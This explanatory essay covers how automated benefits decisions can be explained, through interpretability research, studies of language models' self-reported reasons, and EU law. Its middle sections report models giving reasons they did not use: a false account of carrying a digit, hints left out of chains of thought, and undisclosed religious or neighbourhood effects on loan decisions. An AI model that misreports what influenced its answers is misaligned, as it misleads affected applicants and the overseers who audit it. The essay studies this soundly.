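Factor methods often ignore this difference by design. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, however differently they are built. They require an explanation method to assign identical contributions for two such networks, a condition they call implementation invariance. SHAP satisfies this condition, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Counterfactual explanations also satisfy it, because they report only what the output would have been if the input had been different.

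The condition makes sense because dividing the credit or blame for an output among the inputs doesn't require knowing the network's internal structure. Also, a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function with different sets of parameter values, and the random starting point of training may determine which set it ends up with. It would be odd if the starting point changed the contributions in Ms A's letter. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that without the condition, contributions might reflect "unimportant aspects of model structure".

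However, some aspects of a model's structure do matter, such as a step that treats people as emigrants. Dropping the condition wouldn't reveal that step either. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that work backwards through a network's layers, can produce different contributions for equivalent networks. These methods still assign contributions only to inputs, so Ms A might get a different split between her income and her address, but she would learn nothing about the emigrant signal.

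### When it matters which program is running

The difference matters once the software receives inputs that nobody tested. Suppose the office upgrades its address check to report a partial match, such as the right street with the wrong flat number, as 0.5. The lookup program has no row for this value and stops with an error. For someone with an income change and a partial match, the signal program calculates 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.50, which is just enough for a review. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the four original scores alone.

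*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for studying mechanisms. If an account of a network doesn't refer to the parameters that do the computing, it is hard to predict how the network will perform on a different kind of data or to make precise changes to it.

The second case is a change to the software. Suppose the supplier improves the signal by also setting it to 1 for anyone with a foreign bank account. Ms A's neighbour has an income change, a matching address and a foreign account. His score rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and the office reviews him. To make the same change to the lookup program, the supplier would have to add rows for people with foreign accounts and choose a score for each. Someone would at least have to look at the row for people like him.

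The most serious case is a hidden stand-in for nationality. A model with hundreds of input fields may not receive an applicant's nationality, but it could still combine a foreign pension, the language of the application form and payments abroad into an internal quantity that closely tracks it. A factor explanation might divide the effect among forty inputs, each with too small a share to be mentioned in a letter. An auditor who found the internal quantity could set it to zero, rerun last year's applications and count how many were no longer selected for review.

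If the office knows applicants' nationalities, it can find unequal review rates without examining the model's internals. But it couldn't tell from the rates whether the inequality comes from one signal that a developer could remove or from many separate facts.

The label on a signal also needs evidence. In the signal program, "probably moved abroad" is just one fact multiplied by the other. The developers could have called it "both facts present" and the program would run the same way. Nobody labels the internal quantities of a trained network in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

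### Finding, tracing and testing internal steps

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The first difficulty is that individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own.

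Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this problem for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model that approximates what the neurons do using 30 million features. These features are quantities inside the network, unlike the input features of a benefits model, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers labelled them by looking at the texts in which they were active.

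They then traced how the internal features affected one another for a particular prompt, and removed the weak connections. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step was also active.

Because this map describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, its answer changed to Sacramento.

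A medical example is closer to Ms A's case. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model for one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. Like "probably moved abroad", preeclampsia was an intermediate conclusion that affected the result although nobody had entered it. The features' label has independent support here, because some of them are most active on the word "preeclampsia" itself.

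Finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts present partway through a model's layers. If the lens showed "abroad" for Ms A's application, an auditor would know which concept to test, but would still have to alter the model's internal representation of it and check whether the score changed.

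A mechanism can also be capable of producing a result without being the one that produced it. Researchers call a set of connected internal parts a circuit, which *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines as "sufficient to produce a target behavior". ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes the same distinction between a justification, which only has to be sufficient, and a rationale, which is what the system based its decision on. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the indirect steps in their maps may not exist in the original model, and they consider changes in its output the most important check.

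### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A factor explanation may reveal little about the mechanism behind a result. In the sum 36 + 59, for example, 36 contributes 36 to the answer and 59 contributes 59, compared with 0 + 0. These contributions are the same whether a language model, a pocket calculator or a child with a pencil does the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has the equivalent of a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1 from one column to the next, although the model described doing so when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

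The same feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical observations, one period started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

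This is good evidence that mechanism explanations can provide information that factor explanations don't. A step found in how the model adds 36 and 59 also helped explain how it completes a bibliography, and nobody could have worked that out from how much each number contributed to the answer.

The method, though, gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per case, an office that opened 1,000 reviews a month would need about 20 full-time analysts for the explanations alone.

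### How much the methods of 2026 account for

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the network's own parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original, rather than using a replacement model. As few pieces as possible should matter for any input, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token (a word or fragment of a word).

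The researchers measured what the pieces account for by removing or weakening them in different ways and testing how well the model still predicted the next token. The original model had a loss, or average prediction error, of 2.71, and the altered versions had losses of up to 3.02. To gauge the size of that increase, the researchers also calculated how far into its training the original model had been when it predicted only as well as the altered versions.

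| What stays switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important pieces, under several definitions | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row is the most relevant to explanation, because an explanation has to rely on only a few of the pieces. Keeping every piece shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the model. Still, 8 to 12 per cent isn't a bad result. The only earlier figure that Bushnaq and colleagues could find was 10 per cent, for a method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their method covers a whole model, although a much smaller one.

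The researchers also had an algorithm search for the most damaging ways to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps, the output was still somewhat like the original model's, but after 160 it was not. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't be desirable. They used what they had learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is a more practical sign that they understood part of it.

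According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), this would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to be applied to the largest language models. The paper proposes a method that recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. That would suit a benefits office, which only needs to know how a model handles applications.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons again, this time in the much larger language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model's performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each studied neuron does. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage,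 and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it.

The 95 per cent figure comes from a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, random text will seldom contain one. The 73 per cent figure is more impressive, but it measures only how well a description captures one neuron. Explaining a result also requires knowing how the neurons involved worked together to produce it.

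Researchers disagree about how far this progress goes. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the neuron study, had earlier argued in a blog post that networks may be much easier to read than people thought. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives his example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. The neuron study, published three weeks after that report, provides some of the evidence that Potts found missing, but it doesn't refute Hilton, because describing parts one at a time can leave most of their interactions unexplained.

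Methods that use a stand-in for the model also have a reliability problem. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested models from five open families by rewording sentences and checking how many of the stand-in's 20 most active internal features stayed in the top 20. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 stayed, averaged over the layers of each model. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did.

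In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned biological culture, but after a synonym swap they concerned workplace culture. An auditor relying on them would have blocked the first request and approved the second. The stand-in may not be the cause every time, because 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings also changed the underlying model's next-token prediction. Retraining one stand-in reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive a rewording.

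### When a correct description doesn't help

A complete explanation of the mechanism could be far too long for Ms A to read. Even in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a 300-token letter would involve about 61,500 uses of a piece (205 per token). Someone would have to shorten the explanation, and could leave out an embarrassing step, just as they could leave out an embarrassing factor. Lindsey and colleagues describe their simplified diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined".

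A short mechanism explanation may not help her either. For the signal program, the office could truthfully write that the software multiplied 1 by 1 and added 0.30, but she can hardly dispute the multiplication. "The software treated you as someone who has probably moved abroad" is more useful, because she can send the caseworker proof that she still lives in the country. But the proof wouldn't lower her score, because the program has no input for it. Correcting her address would lower it, but she learns that from the factor explanation.

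Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work with explanations of language-processing systems. The interviewees wanted explanations to be both faithful and simple, and 73 per cent were not very satisfied with the methods they used. They may be dissatisfied because a faithful account of a large network's mechanism is usually not simple. The sample is small and consists of experts, not people affected by a decision.

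The companies that build language models haven't made fully explaining how the models work internally their main goal either. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems in 2025. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to understand models fully. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey doesn't present this as giving up on looking inside models. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes internal monitoring more urgent.

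### Models with a readable structure

When a model is simple enough to read, the factors behind a result are nearly the same as the mechanism that produced it. For example, a rent formula might start at 300 euros, add 10 euros per square metre and add 200 euros for a balcony. It would estimate 1,000 euros for a flat of 50 square metres with a balcony. The 500 euros for floor area and the 200 euros for the balcony are steps in the calculation, and they are also the contributions of those two factors compared with a reference value of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect such products of coefficients and feature values to debug linear models.

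When the formula includes an interaction, the two kinds of explanation differ slightly. The formula in the signal program has terms of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30 for Ms A, while her Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25. The Shapley calculation divides the 0.30 equally between the two facts, so neither Shapley value appears in the program. If the office publishes the formula, it would do better to print the three terms, because they show her that the combination counted for more than either fact alone.

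The lookup program is readable too, although all it does is find the right row. Publishing its code would show that it has no hidden signal for emigration. It wouldn't show why the fourth row contains 0.70 instead of 0.40, because the reason lies in the training data or in a decision by the developers. Reading a model also doesn't show how its input features were produced, so if a separate program decides whether an address matches, someone has to explain that program as well.

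Developers can try to build some of this readability into neural networks. Barez and colleagues cover several attempts, such as training networks with few active connections or few active internal features. Restricting a model this way may make it less accurate, so whether the office should insist on a readable model depends partly on how much accuracy would be lost.

### Is only a mechanism explanation a real explanation?

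The better factor methods can identify what caused a result. When the office changes Ms A's address, reruns the program and gets 0.30, it has found a cause of her result by experiment, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Some people still regard factor explanations as mere summaries of a model's behaviour, and think that a real explanation has to describe the process. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is unfair to the better factor methods when it contrasts asking which inputs "correlate with a model's output" with identifying the computations that produce it.

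The claim also confuses two questions. If Ms A asks why the office picked her and not her neighbour, the answer is her address mismatch. That answer is correct for both programs, and it doesn't require a description of how either one works. If she asks how the software arrived at 0.70, the mismatch is only part of the answer. NIST's framework uses "explainability" only for this second question, while ISO/IEC 22989 uses it for the first.

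Anyone who requires an explanation to describe the mechanism also has to choose a level of description. "Probably moved abroad" involves a multiplication, which is carried out by a series of machine instructions, which are carried out by switching transistors. If only the lowest level counted, the preeclampsia finding wouldn't be an explanation, and few people would deny that it is one, even though it also summarizes many smaller steps. If a summary of internal steps can count as an explanation, there is no obvious reason to exclude a true statement about which inputs made the difference.

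It is more useful to ask whether the answer to someone's question depends on which program is running.

| Question | Lookup program | Signal program |
|---|---|---|
| What would have avoided Ms A's review? | Removing either fact | Removing either fact |
| Why did the office pick her and not her neighbour? | Her address mismatch | Her address mismatch |
| Did the software have a step for people who have probably moved abroad? | No | Yes, and it was decisive |
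| What happens when the address check reports a partial match? | The program stops with an error | It may trigger a review |

A factor explanation fully answers the first two questions. The last two require some knowledge of the mechanism, and they matter most to auditors and developers. But Ms A also has good reason to ask the third, because if the software treated her as an emigrant, she may have to convince a caseworker that she never left.

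## Reasons that a language model states for its own answer

If the benefits office asks a language model to assess Ms A's file and give its reasons, the model will name factors in plain words. These reasons meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability only if the factors influenced the result. A model can give a plausible reason that it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59.

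Few researchers can compare a model's account with its traced internal steps, so most test it from the outside.

### Planting a hint

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model answers C the first time and B the second, the remark probably influenced the result. The researcher then checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the professor or only argue for B on its merits.

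Turpin and colleagues established this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they changed the prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern. These changes altered the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

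In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which produce a long text called a chain of thought before they answer. They added six types of hint to academic and graduate-level science questions. The hints included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the suggested answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

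Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public. In 35,856 runs with a hint towards a wrong answer, the models switched to that answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent by model. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 75 per cent of the time, almost twice its earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading more generous. A second way of grading the same texts gave an overall rate of 83 per cent.

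The rate is therefore not a fixed property of a model, but comparisons between hints within the study are more reliable. The models mentioned the hint about unauthorized access 79 per cent of the time, the professor 54 per cent, and their own supposed earlier answer 36 per cent.

### What the final answer discloses

Ms A would normally read only the final answer, but the chain of thought may disclose much more. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, but the prompts asked the models only to select an answer, so a short reply without reasons isn't surprising.

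In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told the model in each prompt to end with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". They added a user's suggestion to 1,708 questions, then ran each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in the four reruns. The reruns make it less likely that a random change of answer counts as influence.

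Of the eleven leading models tested, nine cited a suggestion as an influence in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had affected their answer. The table shows five of the eleven.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it mattered | Credited it when it didn't matter | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
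| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

The third column is necessary because a model could credit every influential suggestion just by crediting all suggestions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the criterion that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates in cases where the suggestion changed the decision and cases where it didn't. GPT-5.5 was right in 55 per cent of the former and 77 per cent of the latter, which gives 0.66. Guessing would give 0.50, and GPT-5 mini did little better despite its high rate of disclosure.

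These low rates apply to a small number of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 followed an influential suggestion on only 126 of about 3,400 prompts, so the rates do not mean that nine in ten of its explanations are false. But questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is in hardship, probably leave more room for influence than trivia questions do.

The influence of retrieved documents may be harder to notice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models clues about a person's preferences, such as their political leanings, and put the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model appeared to have called. When an answer followed the preference, every model's chain of thought recorded a decision to follow it less often if the clue came from the tool than if it came from the user. Such decisions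 were also recorded less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. A caseworker's software would usually retrieve an applicant's file through a tool.

Training can improve disclosure. Zhou and colleagues took a small model's own answers, corrected only the final line to match the measured influence, and trained the model on the result. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training it instead to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought left the final answer's balanced accuracy at 0.50. But a model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting the output of a search tool, so an office would have to test disclosure on the kinds of document it uses.

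### Decisions about loans and mortgages

Adding a professor's opinion to a trivia question is an artificial test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for undisclosed factors in language models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers' software proposed factors that might influence a decision, edited applications to add or remove them, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's stated reasons mentioned those factors.

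In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical in both versions. The model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response, but wrote in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12 per cent of responses cited religion. Each explanation would have looked reasonable by itself, and only the comparison shows that the debt ratio didn't account for the different decisions.

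The stated reasons can also change when the decision doesn't. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four small open models assessed 8,373 real mortgage applications twice. The applicant's finances stayed the same, but one version used a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white one with a similar relative income. Even when a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. One model gave an average of 2.46 reasons for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 2.27 for the mostly white ones. An applicant might therefore try to fix a problem that the model listed only because of her address.

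The models had to choose from nine standard reasons used by US lenders, and neighbourhood was not one of them. A model that relied on neighbourhood could have disclosed this only as "other", so the form prevented a full explanation. But that doesn't excuse giving different reasons when the finances were identical.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Every explanation in ordinary language leaves things out, and what it includes may still have affected the answer. When they replaced chains of thought that omitted the hint with three dots, the answer changed in over 20 per cent of cases in many of their tests, so the text had contributed to those answers.

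Over 16 attempts at the same question, one small model had almost a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a model that mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of independent attempts would do about as well. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of mentioning hints in metadata.

The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", and it is a good reason not to dismiss a whole chain of thought over one omission. It is less useful to Ms A, who receives one letter. If the letter leaves out the factor that changed her result, she can't contest that factor, whether the letter is called incomplete or unfaithful.

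### When stated reasons match behaviour

In other experiments, models could report the factors behind their choices with some accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

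The researchers then had the models make new choices and used a regression to estimate how heavily they weighted each attribute. Separately, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the original models, which had not been trained to have these preferences, the correlation was close to 0, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 and also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

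Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar partial match without training the models. They had eight model configurations choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80 per cent of new ones. In 61 per cent of cases, the model named the same attribute that the regression identified as most important. Some mismatches may come from errors in the regression, since it mispredicted a fifth of the choices. When they replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named it.

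Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on cases such as diagnosing heart disease. A second model saw one patient's details and the first model's diagnosis, then predicted the first model's diagnosis for a similar real patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that came from adding the explanation. For example, a rise from 70 to 79 per cent would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

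Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the other model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

About 6 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

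These results are compatible with the hint experiments. An explanation that correctly names income and debt can help predict most loan decisions even if it doesn't mention that a sentence about religion changes a few of them. The positive studies also mostly test factors that everyone expects to matter, whereas the hint experiments test factors that shouldn't, and an applicant needs to know about both kinds.

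### A refusal letter drafted by a language model

Suppose Ms A applies for a hardship payment, which the rules leave to the caseworker's judgement. The caseworker gives a language model the file and asks it to decide the claim and draft the reasons. The file shows that Ms A spends 38 per cent of her income on rent. It also contains an old note in which another caseworker called her "not very credible". The model recommends refusing the claim, and the draft letter gives one reason, that spending 38 per cent of her income on rent leaves her enough to live on.

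The letter alone doesn't show whether the rent influenced the decision. To find out, the office could change the rent to 50 per cent of her income, remove the note, or do both, and run the model several times on each version. The results might follow any of these three patterns.

| File given to the model | Rent decides | Either is enough | Note decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
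| Rent raised to 50% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Note removed | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Both changes | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If Ms A's rent determines the result, the letter correctly states what influenced it. The letter then gives a rationale in the sense of ISO/IEC TS 6254, and Ms A could get a different result by showing that her rent is actually higher.

If the low rent and the note are each enough for a refusal, the letter gives at least a justification by citing the rent. The rent may still have played no part, because the note would have led to a refusal anyway. Rerunning the model can't settle whether it did, since removing either ground alone doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues accept the same limit in their own test, which measures whether an answer changes, not whether the model relied on something internally. Finding that out would require studying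 the model's internal mechanism.

If the model refused because of the note, the letter is false. The rent was neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal, and without the note the model might have called 38 per cent a heavy burden, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the debt ratio. Ms A would collect rent receipts when she should be disputing the note. A fourth possibility is that the model refuses only when the rent is low and the note is present, in which case the letter is true but incomplete.

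Running each of the four versions ten times would be easy, at 40 runs in total. Choosing what to vary is harder, because a real file might contain 200 statements and the important one might be a detail nobody suspects. Testing each statement separately ten times would take 2,000 runs and would still miss the effects of combinations of statements. The drafted reasons are useful for choosing which factors to test first, but the office also has to test factors that aren't in the letter.

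The caseworker might instead decide the claim herself and ask the model only to draft the reasons. The model then has no record of what persuaded her, so its draft is at best a justification until she compares it with her own reasons. People don't always know their own reasons well either. If she accepts the model's recommendation without assessing the file, signing the letter doesn't make it true.

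If nobody should consider the note, a clerk can remove it before the model receives the file. This is simpler than asking the model whether the note mattered.

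## The legal duty to explain automated government decisions

If the benefits office refuses Ms A a hardship payment, it probably owes her reasons even if no computer was involved. Since 1979, French authorities have had to justify unfavourable decisions in writing, giving the legal and factual grounds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that an official who decides to stop someone's welfare payments should state the reasons and the evidence. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and courts often require them as a matter of fairness.

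These older duties concern the legal ground of a decision, meaning the rule the authority applied and the facts it found, rather than the computation behind the decision. In the hardship case, the legal ground might be a rule that refuses payments to people who have enough to live on after rent, and a finding that Ms A has enough. A letter could state both correctly without mentioning that a language model recommended the refusal, or that an old note calling her "not very credible" affected the recommendation.

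The legal ground is even less informative when the law gives an authority wide discretion. If the office may review any application, "the law allows us to review your application" is a complete legal ground for the fraud review, and Ms A learns nothing about the role of her income or address. Newer laws on automated decisions therefore also require authorities to disclose information about the computation, though how much varies by law.

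### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally have to rely on such a law.

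Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the public or private organization that decides why and how to process the data, has to answer, normally within a month. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" in this sense only in its preamble.

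The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

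An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to act, although the agency had provided nothing further. CK challenged this refusal, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to provide a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check this information.

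The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency can't satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. For Ms A, that would be a counterfactual explanation, such as what her fraud score would have been with a correct address.

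The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be true. Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, grounds that would merely have been sufficient for a decision can count as an explanation. The GDPR requires the agency to explain how it arrived at the bad rating it gave the phone company, including why that rating differed from the good score it sent CK.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise such a secret, and the Court ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A controller that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could therefore compare the formula with what the agency told CK, even though she might never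 see it herself.

The case concerned a private credit agency, so it leaves some questions open for public authorities. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only when the decision rests on a contract or consent. When a law authorizes automated decisions, as it would for a benefits office, that law must provide the safeguards. The right to ask about the logic behind a decision applies in both situations.

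Ms A also has to show that her case falls under Article 22. The program triggers a fraud review at 0.50 without involving a caseworker, but a review might not affect her significantly unless the office suspends her payments in the meantime. The refusal of a hardship payment certainly affects her, but a caseworker signs it. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a third party "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the caseworker's signature probably wouldn't take the refusal outside Article 22 if the caseworker almost always follows the model, but it probably would if the caseworker assesses each file independently.

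### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human makes the final decision. It applies when a deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Where other EU law already provides this right, that law applies instead.

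It is unclear whether the main elements include the factors that influenced the AI system. The office could write that a language model recommended refusing the hardship payment, that a caseworker checked the recommendation, and that Ms A has enough to live on after rent. That would explain the model's role and the legal ground, but not the effect of the old note. The act's preamble supports a more demanding reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Ms A can't contest the note if she doesn't know that it influenced the model.

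It is also uncertain when people will be able to use the right. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed many duties under the AI Act, partly because the supporting technical standards were late.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
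| The same sections, for AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

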